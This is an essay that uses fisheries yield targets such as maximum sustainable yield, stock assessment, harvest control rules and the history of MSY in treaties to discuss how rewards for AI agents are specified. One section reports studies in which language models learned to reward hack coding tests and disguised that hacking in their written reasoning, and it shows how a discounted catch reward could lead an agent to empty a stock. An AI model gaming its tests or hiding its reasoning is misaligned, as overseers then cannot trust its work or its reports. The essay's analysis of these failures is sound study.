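# Specifying objectives for AI that acts on living systems: lessons from fisheries yield targets

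## Two control loops: managing a fishery and rewarding an AI

Fisheries managers decide how much fish people may take from the sea, and when, where and with what gear. They mostly manage one stock at a time, a stock being a population of one species that they treat as a unit. Fish grow and breed, and a stock's surplus production is its yearly growth beyond what is needed to keep its biomass (total weight) constant. A fleet can take this surplus every year without shrinking the stock. The surplus is small when fish are scarce or crowded, and it peaks somewhere in between. That peak is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest average catch a stock can supply indefinitely under constant conditions. Managers have used this single number as their target for about seventy years. In that time, some stocks have collapsed and some have recovered. Governments have revised targets that turned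 out to be wrong, and have occasionally varied the fishing on purpose to see what would happen.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), like fishery managers, use measurable targets. A developer can seldom describe fully how a system should act, and so writes a reward specification, which is a function, rubric or feedback process that scores the system's behaviour in training or use. What the developer wants is the goal, and the measurable quantity that training pursues in its place is a proxy. Maximum sustainable yield (MSY) is also a proxy, since people want food and income from a fishery, and a sea that goes on producing both. An AI system that set catch limits would combine the two kinds of proxy, one inside the other. What does the fisheries record show about designing a reward specification, monitoring it, and revising it when pursuing the proxy no longer serves the goal?

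### One year of cod

Pacific cod in the eastern Bering Sea, off Alaska, go through the whole management cycle every year, starting with a trawl survey. Scientists at NOAA, the US government's ocean agency, have surveyed the shelf every summer since 1982, except 2020, using a standard design. *Results of the 2025 Eastern and Northern Bering Sea Continental Shelf* (Markowitz, Charriere and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 survey, in which two chartered trawlers sampled 350 stations on a regular grid between May and July. The grid matters because skippers go where the fish are, which makes the fleet's own catch per unit effort (CPUE), meaning the catch per hour, haul or day of fishing, a cheaper but less representative index of abundance.

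NOAA Fisheries (2024) sorts stock assessment data into abundance, biology and catch in its training slides for new members of US fishery councils. Survey crews supply the abundance data and much of the biological data. *Stock Assessment Basics*, an archived NOAA page, lists dockside monitors, logbooks and observers at sea as sources of catch data.

The survey trends, the biology and the recorded catches all go into a stock assessment, a statistical model that estimates the stock's size and mortality. The model works backward to find the history of abundance and fishing mortality that best fits these data. Fishing mortality (F) is the rate at which fish die from fishing, and natural mortality (M) is the rate at which they die from everything else. The same fit also estimates recruitment, the number of young fish that join the stock each year. The archived page likens these models to the ones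 behind weather forecasts, which is a little generous because stock estimates, unlike forecasts, can't be checked the next day, and the cod are never fully counted.

Alaska News' *Scientists call for lower Bering Sea cod limit* (2026) reported the latest result, a draft assessment dated 3 November 2026. NOAA's scientists estimated from the summer's survey that there were 27% fewer cod than in 2025, and the fewest since 1989. But the total weight of cod in the survey area rose from 548,000 to about 621,000 tons.

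Managers then judge the stock's state by comparing the estimate with a reference point, a set value of biomass or fishing mortality. Two common reference points are BMSY and FMSY, the biomass and the fishing mortality at which a stock gives its maximum sustainable yield (MSY). Canada uses two reference points for biomass. A stock is in the "critical" zone below the limit reference point (LRP) and is "healthy" above the upper stock reference (USR). For Bering Sea cod, the reference point that mattered in 2026 is 40% of the unfished level of spawning stock biomass (SSB), the weight of the fish old enough to breed. The scientists put the stock at 34% of the unfished level, rising to 35.2% in 2027.

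Below 40%, a harvest control rule lowers the permitted fishing rate. The rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that turns an estimate of the stock into a permitted catch or fishing rate. The spawning stock projected for 2027 was 5.8% below the earlier projection, but the rule magnified the drop, and the recommended catch was 11.7% lower. Catch is rate times stock, so if the rate falls in proportion to the stock, the catch falls with the square of the stock. By this rough calculation, the catch would fall by about 11.3% (0.942 × 0.942 ≈ 0.887), which accounts for most of the cut.

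The resulting ceiling is 123,787 metric tons, 12.5% below the 2026 figure. It is still only a recommendation. Two scientific panels review it, and the North Pacific Fishery Management Council, the regional body that proposes catch limits, votes at its meeting of 4 to 9 December 2026. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS, also called NOAA Fisheries) makes the final decision. NMFS's *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska* (2026), the rule that set the 2026 limits, gives three numbers for each stock: an overfishing limit, an acceptable biological catch no higher than that limit, and a total allowable catch no higher than the acceptable biological catch. The total allowable catch is the quota, the total catch permitted in a season.

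Then the boats go out. By 1 October 2026 they had taken 88% of the year's federal cod limit, not counting a share that belongs to Alaskan villages. Fishing changes the stock's size and mix of ages, and the next summer's survey measures the changed stock.

The fishery loop can lose its assessment step. A government shutdown in late 2025 kept NMFS from preparing that year's assessments, so the 2026 limits rest on projections from 2024. KUCB (2025), a local radio station, reported that the North Pacific Fishery Management Council held the quota for pollock, the region's largest catch, at 1.375 million tons. The Council did so despite what National Fisherman described as a 30% drop in biomass, because young fish were plentiful and a buffer already separated the quota from the biological ceiling. In the Gulf of Alaska, the missing assessment had made managers too cautious. Once an updated assessment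 included the 2025 survey, the Council recommended a cod quota of 30,053 tons there, 38% more than it had in December.

### The matching loop for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions toward some end. Developers often train one by reinforcement learning, which also runs in a loop. The agent receives an observation, such as a programming task and the output of the last test run, and produces an action, such as an edit to the code. The reward specification turns the result into a number, r. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the mapping from observations to actions, so that high-scoring actions become more likely, and the loop repeats. Over many rounds, the algorithm increases the expected total reward for a task of T steps, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], which does not include the goal itself.

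Suppose the goal is a working program and the proxy is a set of tests it must pass. An agent can score well by writing a good program or by interfering with the tests. Interfering with the tests is reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on the reward specification but fails the goal.

Reward hacking is a common result. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four language models on coding tasks whose instructions described three ways of cheating, and all four learned to reward hack. Instructions that forbade the tricks delayed and reduced the hacking but did not stop it. Hacking also emerged when the instructions did not mention the tricks but the models had learned about the test environment from earlier training documents. The training itself seems to matter. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared the language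 model DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a related model that had gone through further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives the exploit rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The benchmark paper describes this as strong evidence of an association. The survey calls it only suggestive, for one model family under one protocol, which seems the safer reading.

| | Cod fishery, eastern Bering Sea | AI agent trained on coding tasks |
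|---|---|---|
| Goal | Food and income from a sea that stays productive | Software that does what its users need |
| Proxy | Long-term yield of one stock | Score on a set of tests |
| Measurement | Trawl survey and catch records, read through a model | Automatic run of the tests |
| Actor | The fleet, under a quota that managers set | The agent, under a policy that training adjusts |
| System | The stock, its prey and predators, the ocean | The code and the computer it runs on |
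| Time lag | Months from survey to quota, years from spawning to catch | Seconds or minutes from action to reward, though a hidden defect may surface much later |
| Who may change the target | Congress by statute, the Council and NMFS by rule | The developer |

The "actor" row needs care because a fishery has two parties who optimise. Managers steer the stock toward a target, while skippers try to raise their own earnings under the managers' rules. The developer of an AI agent corresponds to the managers, and the agent to the fleet. A proxy can therefore fail because the managers or developer chose or used it badly, because the fleet or agent found a way around it, or both.

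### Goodhart's law

Such failures are named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past data tends to break down when somebody starts using it "for control purposes". In the popular version, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes the idea more exact. A regulator cares about a goal G(s), which depends on the state s of some system, but can act only on a proxy P(s). The regulator accepts only states where P(s) reaches a threshold c, and applies pressure by raising c. A Goodhart effect occurs when that pressure, or some other form of optimisation, makes the statistical link between P and G collapse. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen.

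*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. Let P = G + noise, with both parts normally distributed around zero. The expected value of G, given P, is then P × σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_noise). If the two variances are equal, half of any high score is luck on average. A manager who opens only the grounds with the best survey hauls will pick some that were lucky as well as some that are rich, and the season's catch will be lower than the surveys suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this problem affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes it as seemingly the easiest form to overcome, using Bayesian reasoning. The two views are compatible because a manager can discount the expected luck in advance and still not know which hauls were lucky.

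In the *extremal* variant, pressure moves the system out of the range in which anyone observed the link. The fitted curve may have left out terms that were negligible in the old range, or different mechanisms may govern the new one. For example, a recruitment formula fitted while a stock was large may mislead badly once fishing has made the stock smaller than anyone has seen it. *Embedded Agency* rates this as harder to anticipate than noise because the change can be sharp.

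*Causal* Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who builds windmills based on a model of wind speed, when enough windmills will change the wind. A ministry that estimates abundance from CPUE and also subsidises better sonar will raise CPUE without increasing the number of fish. For AI, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned reward may come to favour length, and selecting on that reward then yields longer answers that are no better.

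The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own aims. When inspectors enforce a quota by counting the catch at the dock, a skipper can throw small dead fish overboard and land only large ones, so the recorded catch stays legal while more fish die. The 2022 paper on reward models left this variant out on the grounds that its models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. That warning seems timely now, because in the 2026 coding experiments the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised hacking when the instructions discouraged it.

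In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that which version holds depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between proxy and goal. Harm is more likely when the tails are long, meaning that huge discrepancies are rare but not negligible.

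### Steering something alive

Unlike code, which stays as the agent left it until somebody edits it, a fish stock keeps changing on its own. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments around the North Atlantic, states in its *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) that fishing mortality is the only variable managers control directly, and that natural swings in stock size can outweigh the effect of fishing in a single year.

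The response is also slow. A quota set in December governs the next year's fishing, and the offspring of the fish it spares take years to grow large enough to catch. A manager who sees no improvement after two seasons cannot easily tell whether the policy has failed or needs more time.

The response is also not smooth. ICES defines a limit, Blim, as the stock size below which there is a high risk of reduced recruitment. The southern part of the North Sea's cod has fallen below it. ICES advised catching no cod in 2026, and estimated that even then the southern cod would have a 44% chance of being below Blim in 2027. But scientists only advise on the target and governments decide it. Norway, the EU and the UK agreed on 14,034 tons, a deep cut from 2025, according to SeafoodSource's *Norway, EU, UK agree to cut quotas in North Sea*.

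A growing predator stock also raises mortality among its prey, and the members of any growing stock compete harder for food. Rates that an assessment holds constant therefore change over time, and ICES considers MSY reference points valid for only about five to ten years.

Nobody observes the state itself. A Shetland fishermen's leader protested that boats "surrounded by cod" could not stay in port for a year. He and the scientists may both have been right, because the North Sea's cod form three substocks that mix outside the spawning season, and ICES (2026) explains that managers cannot treat them separately without real-time genetic data. Fisheries scientists have two main ways of working with this uncertainty. Management strategy evaluation simulates the whole cycle of measuring, deciding and fishing to test a control rule before anyone uses it. Adaptive management treats policies as experiments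 and chooses them partly for what they will teach. Neither lets scientists observe the stock directly. In November 2026, after eight years and several quotas, the Bering Sea scientists lowered their estimate of how many cod were born in 2018.

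## How maximum sustainable yield is calculated, and why a fixed catch is unstable

BMSY and FMSY both come from a curve that relates a stock's yearly growth to its size. The simplest is the logistic curve, which the fisheries biologist Milner Schaefer applied to Pacific halibut and California sardine. In *Some aspects of the dynamics of populations* (1954), he called MSY the "maximum equilibrium catch".

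### The Schaefer model

Let B be the stock's biomass. Without fishing, the stock grows each year by

G(B) = rB(1 − B/K).

The intrinsic growth rate, r, is how fast a very small stock grows in proportion to its size. The carrying capacity, K, is the size at which an unfished stock stops growing. As the fish fill their habitat, the factor in brackets shrinks from 1 to 0. If a fleet takes a catch of C a year, the stock changes at the rate dB/dt = G(B) − C, so it holds steady only when the catch equals the growth. The largest steady catch is therefore at the top of the curve, where the slope, r(1 − 2B/K), is zero:

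BMSY = K/2, MSY = rK/4, FMSY = MSY/BMSY = r/2.

An imaginary stock with r = 0.4 a year and K = 1,000 kilotonnes (kt) has an MSY of 100 kt a year. It produces this yield at a size of 500 kt and a fishing mortality of 0.20.

The fish in this model have no ages, and growth depends only on the current year's biomass. Real stocks respond to changes in biomass after a delay. Gulland and Boerema (1973), in *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels*, worked through a simplified history of Antarctic fin whales, in which the stock falls from 120,000 in 1960 to 70,000 in 1965. Young whales join the stock at age five, in numbers equal to 8% of the stock five years earlier, and 4% of the stock dies naturally each year. In 1965 there are 9,600 recruits, born to the larger stock of 1960, and 2,800 natural deaths. Whalers could take the surplus of 6,800 and leave the stock the same size. But if they held the stock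 at 70,000 this way, the surplus would fall to 2,800 by 1970, because the recruits would then come from the smaller stock of 1965. A manager who treated the 1965 surplus as a sustainable yield would overestimate that yield by a factor of more than two.

Caddy, a scientist at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), described a related error in new fisheries. When a fleet grows quickly, the stock has not yet shrunk in response to the heavier fishing, so catches are higher than that amount of fishing can sustain. In the imaginary stock, a fleet that reached F = 0.3 while 700 kt of fish remained would catch 210 kt a year, while the sustainable catch at that F is 75 kt. The high catches then attract more boats.

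The model also assumes that r and K are the same every year. Gulland and Boerema give the example of haddock on Georges Bank, off New England. Between 1968 and 1969, about 5 million haddock died of natural causes and only 1 million young ones joined the stock, so the stock would have shrunk by about 4 million fish even with no catch.

*Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks* argues that some stocks have no maximum sustainable yield (MSY). In a model with yearly steps, a large enough growth rate r makes the stock repeatedly overshoot its carrying capacity K and fall back, so its growth never settles. In 22 years of data on two octopus species off the Yucatán Peninsula, the paper found that one species had switched from steady to fluctuating dynamics. QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, an open online lecture, treats such oscillations as an artefact of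 the one-year step. That seems right for a long-lived fish like cod, but a yearly step may be close to the biology of octopuses, which breed once and die young.

The model also assumes a single species, with the effects of other species captured only through r and K. It assumes that growth is positive at any stock size above zero, so a stock always recovers once fishing stops. Hatcher, in *Introduction to Natural Resource Economics*, points out that a real stock may have a minimum viable size, below which it would die out even without fishing.

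### What a fixed catch does after a bad year

Suppose managers take the phrase "maximum sustainable yield" literally and set a quota of 100 kt every year. Subtracting 100 from the growth curve and rearranging gives

dB/dt = −0.0004(B − 500)².

A square is never negative, so the net change is never positive. A stock above 500 kt declines toward that level, which does no harm, and a stock at exactly 500 kt stays there. If the stock falls even slightly below 500 kt, it keeps shrinking and cannot recover under this equation.

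The decline is slow at first. The stock takes 2,500 × (1/u₀ − 1/u₁) years to fall from u₀ kt below 500 kt to u₁ kt below it. If a cold spring reduces the stock to 450 kt, it takes 2,500 × (1/50 − 1/250) = 40 years to fall to 250 kt, and only 5 more to reach zero. In the first decade it loses about 12 kt, less than 3% of its weight, which a trawl survey could easily miss. In the forty-first year it loses more than 25 kt. These figures assume that the boats can keep landing 100 kt a year by fishing harder as the stock shrinks.

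A fixed catch is unstable because, on the left-hand side of the curve, a smaller stock also grows less. If the catch stays the same while growth falls, the gap between them widens and the stock keeps shrinking. Gulland and Boerema explained this in 1973, and credited a colleague, Y. Fukuda, with the point that it happens even when the quota matches the average growth. A single poor year for reproduction is enough to start the decline.

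A smaller fixed catch leaves some margin. At 90 kt, growth equals the catch at two stock sizes, about 658 kt and 342 kt. The stock returns to the larger size if it starts above 342 kt and collapses if it starts below. As the quota rises toward 100 kt, the two sizes move closer together, and at 100 kt they merge. Above 100 kt there is no steady state. Mathematicians call this change a bifurcation, and *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) notes that the textbook MSY is exactly at the bifurcation point.

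QuantEcon simulated 2,000 fisheries under each of two policies, all starting at BMSY. It multiplied each year's growth by a random factor that averaged 1 and typically varied by about 15%. Within 100 years, 68.5% of the fisheries with a fixed quota equal to MSY collapsed, while none did under a fixed fishing effort that would yield the same catch if growth did not vary randomly.

### A 10% error in each form of target

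Managers could also have written the optimum as a rate, F = 0.20, meaning that the fleet catches fish at a yearly rate of a fifth of the current stock. After the same cold spring, the stock of 450 kt grows at 99 kt a year and the fleet takes 90 kt, so the stock recovers. It makes up half the shortfall in under four years.

The two forms also differ in how much harm an error does. Overestimating MSY by 10% gives a fixed catch of 110 kt a year, which empties a stock of 500 kt in about 20 years, although 384 kt remain after the first 10. Overestimating FMSY by 10% gives a rate of 0.22. At a constant rate F, the stock settles where growth equals the catch, at K(1 − F/r). Here that is 450 kt, which yields 0.22 × 450 = 99 kt a year. In general, a proportional error of e in the rate reduces the long-run yield to MSY × (1 − e²), so a 10% error reduces it by 1% and a 50% error by 25%.

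A third way to write the same optimum is as the amount of fish to leave in the water. Managers then let the fleet catch whatever exceeds 500 kt, and close the fishery when the stock is below that. *Revisiting Fishery Sustainability Targets* recounts a proof by the mathematician William Reed that such a rule gives the largest long-run catch when growth varies at random.

| Form of the target | Correct value | Catch rate with 450 kt in the water | Change in the stock at that point | Result of a 10% error toward more fishing |
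|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed catch | 100 kt a year | 100 kt a year | −1 kt a year | From 500 kt, stock gone in about 20 years |
| Fixed rate | 0.20 a year | 90 kt a year | +9 kt a year | Settles at 450 kt, yields 99 kt a year |
| Fixed stock left in the sea | 500 kt | 0 | +99 kt a year | Settles at 450 kt, yields 99 kt a year |

Fishers and processors like a fixed catch because it is predictable. *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty* compares the two rules and describes constant catches as stable but prone to excessive fishing when the stock is low. Leaving a fixed stock in the water is the opposite extreme, and Gulland and Boerema warned that this rule can permit a very large catch one year and none the next. Fishing at a fixed rate falls between these extremes. Many later control rules also lower the rate when a stock is low, as the one for Bering Sea cod does.

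A fixed rate also has weaknesses. *Coexistence, extinction, and optimal harvesting in discrete-time stochastic population models* (2019) proves that, under fairly general conditions, random fluctuations make any fixed rate yield less on average than it would in a constant environment. A fixed rate also requires more information than a fixed catch. In a few fisheries, managers can hold the rate steady by limiting fishing effort, but boats and gear keep changing, so they usually have to set a quota by multiplying the rate by an estimate of the stock. If the estimate is always 10% too high, the effective rate is F = 0.22, which reduces the yield only slightly. If it is always double the true stock, the effective rate is F = 0.40, which equals r, and the stock dwindles to nothing. The self-correction works only as long as the estimate falls when the stock does.

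Lingcod off the US Pacific coast, an example QuantEcon uses, behaved much as the model predicts. Fishing mortality was above FMSY for nearly three decades from the early 1970s, and by 1993 biomass had fallen to 27% of BMSY. A rebuilding plan in 1999 cut fishing mortality to well below FMSY, and by 2004 the stock was above BMSY again. The unusually large number of lingcod born in 1999 also helped the stock recover.

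A developer who writes a reward for an agent that sets quotas must also choose between an amount and a rate. Suppose the agent earns the full reward for every year in which the fleet lands 100 kt. It can do this almost as easily with a stock of 450 kt as with 500 kt, and can keep doing it for decades by having the fleet fish harder. A reward for keeping F close to 0.20 comes from the same point on the same curve, but it favours a smaller catch after a bad year. The two rewards encourage different behaviour only when the stock differs from the level predicted by the model, so a developer who tests them only at 500 kt will find no difference.

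### Costs, and what an owner would choose

The calculation of MSY leaves out the cost of fishing. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most overexploitation happens because the sea's resources "yield no economic rent", where rent is what an owner could keep after paying for boats and crews. Suppose fish sell at a constant price, the cost of catching a tonne rises as fish get scarcer, and boats break even when the stock is 200 kt. Yearly profit is then proportional to (B − 200)(1 − B/1,000), which peaks at a stock of 600 kt, halfway between 200 and 1,000 kt. There the fleet catches 96 kt a year with a fifth less effort than at MSY. Economists call this most profitable catch the maximum economic yield (MEY).

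Without an owner or a regulator, boats keep joining the fishery until the profit is gone. The stock ends up at 200 kt, and the fleet uses twice as much effort as it would at MEY to catch two-thirds as much fish.

MEY is a better objective than MSY if people want profit, but it has rarely been official policy. When Squires and Vestergaard reviewed the idea in *Putting Economics into Maximum Economic Yield* in 2015, only Australia's federal fisheries had formally adopted it as their target. MEY also depends on whose gains are counted, and including the benefits to processors, shops and consumers lowers the best stock size. They left open whether that stock size would still exceed BMSY after a full accounting that included new technology and biodiversity.

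### The discount rate is part of the objective

Both optima treat a tonne of fish caught in thirty years as equal to a tonne caught today. Businesses, however, discount future income at some rate δ, because money they have now can earn interest. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that, with discounting, an owner with full control of a fishery can maximise profit by wiping out the stock.

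The reasoning is easiest when catching fish costs nothing. A tonne caught today is worth one tonne. If the owner leaves it in the sea, it adds to the yearly growth by the slope of the curve, r(1 − 2B/K), and a yearly gain of that size forever is worth the slope divided by δ. The owner should therefore fish the stock down until the slope equals δ, which happens at

B = (K/2)(1 − δ/r).

For the same stock, the formula gives BMSY (500 kt) at δ = 0 and 375 kt at δ = 0.1. An owner who moves from 500 kt to 375 kt gains 125 kt at once and gives up 6.25 kt a year forever, which at 10% is worth 62.5 kt today. At δ = 0.4 or more, the formula gives zero or less, because the stock never grows faster than 40% a year and the owner does better to sell all the fish and invest the money.

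Costs counteract this by raising the best stock size, because the last fish are the most expensive to find. Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, combine the two effects in a "modified golden rule", which adds the savings from fishing a denser stock to the slope before setting the sum equal to δ. If boats break even at 200 kt and δ = 0.1, the best stock under this rule is about 523 kt, slightly above BMSY. Even at δ = 0.4, it is about 370 kt.

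Some real fisheries seem to bear this out. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, calculated the most profitable stock for four very different fisheries, and in all four it was larger than BMSY, even for the slow-growing orange roughy. In Lake Malawi, *Optimal fishing effort for commercial catfish (Clarias gariepinus) fishery* found that raising the discount rate from zero to 50% lowered the best stock by only 2%, although it raised the best effort by 29%. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, showed that when benefits are not proportional to the catch, extinction is optimal only for stocks that are already small.

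But costs protect a stock only if they rise as it shrinks. Hatcher notes that fish in dense schools may be nearly as cheap to catch when few remain as when there are many. The formula that ignores costs is a fair approximation for these fish.

Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future too, by giving later rewards less weight in the sum that training increases. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, write this objective as the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t (not the growth rate) and γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With one step a year, a discount rate of δ corresponds to γ = 1/(1 + δ). If the reward is the catch, an agent that optimises perfectly will hold the imaginary stock at 375 kt when γ is 0.91, and will catch every fish when γ is 0.71 or less. An end date can also lead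 an agent to catch every fish, even with γ = 1, because an agent rewarded only for catch loses nothing by taking all that remain in the final year.

A yearly interest rate differs slightly from the continuous rate in Clark's formula. Sau, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal harvesting under annuity and compound interest laws*, give the conversion δ = ln(1 + i), where i is the yearly rate. A yearly rate of 10% is therefore a continuous rate of 9.5%, and using 9.5% instead of 10% in the formula raises the best stock from 375 to 381 kt. They also observe that harvesters set δ according to their own preferences.

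The length of the step matters much more. AI developers often choose γ partly for technical reasons, since a lower value can make training easier. A common choice is 0.99. If each step is a year, γ = 0.99 gives a discount rate of 1%, and the best stock is 487 kt. With monthly steps, 0.99 compounds to a continuous rate of about 12% a year, and the best stock falls to about 350 kt. With weekly steps, the rate is about 52%, and the agent's best policy is to catch every fish.

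## How one number became the goal in law

The best size for the imaginary stock is 500 kt if people want the largest catch and 600 kt if they want the largest profit. International law favours the largest catch, but the yield curve doesn't determine which goal is better. *The Evolution of Fisheries Management Philosophy* (Nielsen, 1976) cites the biologist William Royce, who argued that the curve's maximum is just a property of the model and is not desirable merely because it exists.

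### From bookkeeping to policy

By the 1870s, writers were comparing a fish stock to money in the bank, whose owner does best to spend only the interest. In the 1930s the British biologist E. S. Russell turned the analogy into an equation, in which next year's stock equals this year's plus recruits and growth, minus natural deaths and the catch. Longhurst, in *Mismanagement of Marine Fisheries*, traces the idea of a maximum yield to the logistic curve, which Johan Hjort and Michael Graham explored after other scientists rediscovered it in the 1920s. Graham argued that an unregulated fishery ends up unprofitable, so governments should limit fishing early and study the effects as they go.

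In 1948 the State Department made Wilbert Chapman, a fish biologist from the US West Coast, its first fisheries attaché. Within months he had written the country's policy for the high seas. Chapman (1948), in *United States Policy with Regard to High Seas Fisheries*, gave its aim as "the maximum production of food from the sea on a sustained basis" and called the policy "extremely simple". He held that too little fishing was as wasteful as too much, because uncaught fish die anyway and feed nobody. He illustrated this with a bell-shaped curve of catch against fishing intensity. The historian Carmel Finley points out that its axes have no numbers and that Chapman gave no data or references for it. Schaefer's paper with the mathematics behind the curve came out more than five years later.

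### Finley's case that politics came first

Finley (2007) argues in *The Tragedy of Enclosure* that the US government adopted maximum sustainable yield (MSY) as a goal to serve its foreign policy, and that the goal then shaped the science. Her evidence is mostly letters and State Department memoranda.

The department faced conflicting demands over fisheries. Californian tuna boats wanted to fish close to Latin America, where governments were claiming wider territorial waters. Salmon companies wanted Japanese boats kept out of Bristol Bay in Alaska. The navy wanted narrow territorial waters everywhere so that its ships could pass. Chapman's curve helped with all of this. If a stock was on the left of the peak, as he said of tuna, fish were going to waste and a coastal state had no good reason to turn foreign boats away. If Americans were already fishing a stock at the peak, as he said of Alaskan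 salmon, there was no room for newcomers. The fishery treaties that the United States negotiated in 1949, with Mexico, Costa Rica and the countries fishing the Northwest Atlantic, all adopted MSY as the goal.

In 1955 delegates from 45 countries met in Rome for a United Nations conference on conserving marine life. William Herrington, Chapman's successor, had spent the winter lining up votes. When Graham objected in London that other objectives were equally valid, Herrington replied that MSY was the only one likely to win general backing. Sidney Holt, a British fisheries scientist, wrote a paper against the American idea, arguing that catching the greatest possible weight of fish would require endlessly intense and costly fishing. The paper went through at least four drafts and never appeared in the published proceedings. D. B. Finn, who ran the FAO's fisheries division, wrote in a memo that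 MSY was "an entirely theoretical concept" and a poor basis for recommendations.

The conference adopted the goal anyway, but Mexico and Peru won a vote, 18 to 17, to add a sentence recognising the special interests of coastal states. The United States, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union voted against the addition.

Finley's harshest charge is that Rome shifted the burden of proof, because nobody could restrict a fishery until scientists had shown damage. The text sets a slightly lower standard, calling for measures when evidence shows harm "or that such effects are likely". But a poor country without research ships would have struggled to show even likelihood, so her reading of the effect seems fair.

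Finley is more convincing about how MSY spread than about where it came from. Her own dissertation quotes Spencer Baird, the first head of the US Fish Commission, who wrote in 1877 of keeping the yield of fish "at its largest figure". Nielsen gives reasons for the goal's appeal that have little to do with diplomacy: biologists staffed the early fisheries agencies, they wanted a standard free of political pressure, and in wartime more food was an obvious good. Longhurst agrees with Finley that the rapid acceptance of MSY was almost entirely political, but he dates Schaefer's model to the mid-1940s. Chapman, a close friend of Schaefer's, may well have known of it. Finley found no letter in which Chapman asked scientists what the goal should be, but he may have thought that everybody already agreed.

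### The wording in the treaties

| Year | Text | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | US high seas policy, as published | Maximum food production, sustained year after year |
| 1958 | Geneva convention on fishing | "Optimum sustainable yield", to secure a maximum supply of food |
| 1976 | US fisheries act | "Optimum" yield, based on MSY as modified by economic, social or ecological factors |
| 1982 | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Stocks at levels that can produce MSY, qualified by environmental and economic factors |
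| 2013 | EU fisheries regulation | Stocks above levels that can produce MSY |

The 1958 text contains the word "optimum", but Nielsen reads its intent as "maximum". More importantly, the early texts describe a catch, while the 1982 convention describes the size of stock that could supply it. A stock size is a much safer target than a fixed catch. The United States had proposed nearly the same wording as the convention's in its 1974 draft articles, which Roedel (1975) reprints in *Optimum Sustainable Yield as a Concept in Fisheries Management*.

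The 1982 convention also gave coastal states control of fishing out to 200 miles. American diplomats had used MSY to resist such control. By then, Longhurst writes, all 39 regional fisheries organisations had accepted MSY as the basis for management. Christopher Weld, a lawyer who helped draft the 1976 US act, later doubted that the committee members who approved its definition had "more than a tenuous grasp of the concept". Europe, where scientists had long preferred other models, adopted the goal late. Kell and Fromentin (2006), in *The Illusion of MSY*, trace it to the EU's commitment, under the World Summit on Sustainable Development, to maintain stocks at MSY levels or restore them by 2015. The word "above" in the EU's 2013 wording follows a 1995 UN agreement that treats MSY as a limit.

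### Larkin's epitaph

In 1977 the Canadian zoologist Peter Larkin published *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*. Scientists had decades of experience with the idea by then, and he thought it had failed in several ways.

Larkin's biological worry was recruitment. Fishing at MSY removes most of the older fish, so each year's young come from only a few generations of parents, and a few bad springs in a row can leave too few spawners. In a rough calculation that assumes natural mortality of 0.2 a year and the same number of young fish maturing every year, 37% of the adults in an unfished stock have been mature for at least five years. Fishing at F = 0.20 lowers that share to 14%. Larkin also warned that a "stock" may be a mixture of local populations, and that a fishing rate that suits the average can wipe out the less productive ones.

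He also argued that nobody can take the maximum from every species at once, because species eat each other and the same nets catch several of them. Suppose a fleet can't avoid catching two species together, each with K = 1,000 kt, one with r = 0.4 and the other with r = 0.1. Their separate maximum yields are 100 and 25 kt a year. If the fleet keeps both species alive, it can take at most 80 kt a year in total, at F = 0.08. A manager who maximises the combined catch would instead choose F = 0.20, which yields 100 kt a year but drives the slower-growing species extinct.

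MSY doesn't account for the cost of catching the fish, an omission economists had criticized since the 1950s. It also doesn't specify who gets them. As Larkin wrote in verse, it "didn't spell out how to slice the pie". The same 100 kt could go to a dozen foreign factory ships or to a thousand local boats. Chapman had left this out on purpose, because he thought countries could agree on the size of the catch but not on how to divide it. He left the division to "free enterprise and competition", which favored the country with the largest distant-water fleet.

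### The defence of the original idea

Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph—but it was abused*, agree with Finley about Chapman, calling his curve fake and his use of it the "first abuse" of the concept. But they think Schaefer corrected this in 1954 by deriving the yield curve from the standard ecology of his day, and that the trouble came from later changes.

Their main example is a 1969 version by Pella and Tomlinson, who added a shape parameter, m, that moves the peak of the yield curve. MSY then occurs at a stock of K × m^(1/(1 − m)), which is half of K when m = 2, as in Schaefer's model, and a quarter of K when m = 0.5. A stock at 30% of its unfished size is therefore at 60% of BMSY and in trouble by Schaefer's curve, but at 120% of BMSY if m = 0.5, which lets managers report that it is healthy. Pauly and Froese say that agencies in several major fishing countries have used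 MSY levels of 30 to 40% of carrying capacity. New Zealand applied targets in that range to orange roughy and grouped populations from separate seamounts together, and several of those populations collapsed.

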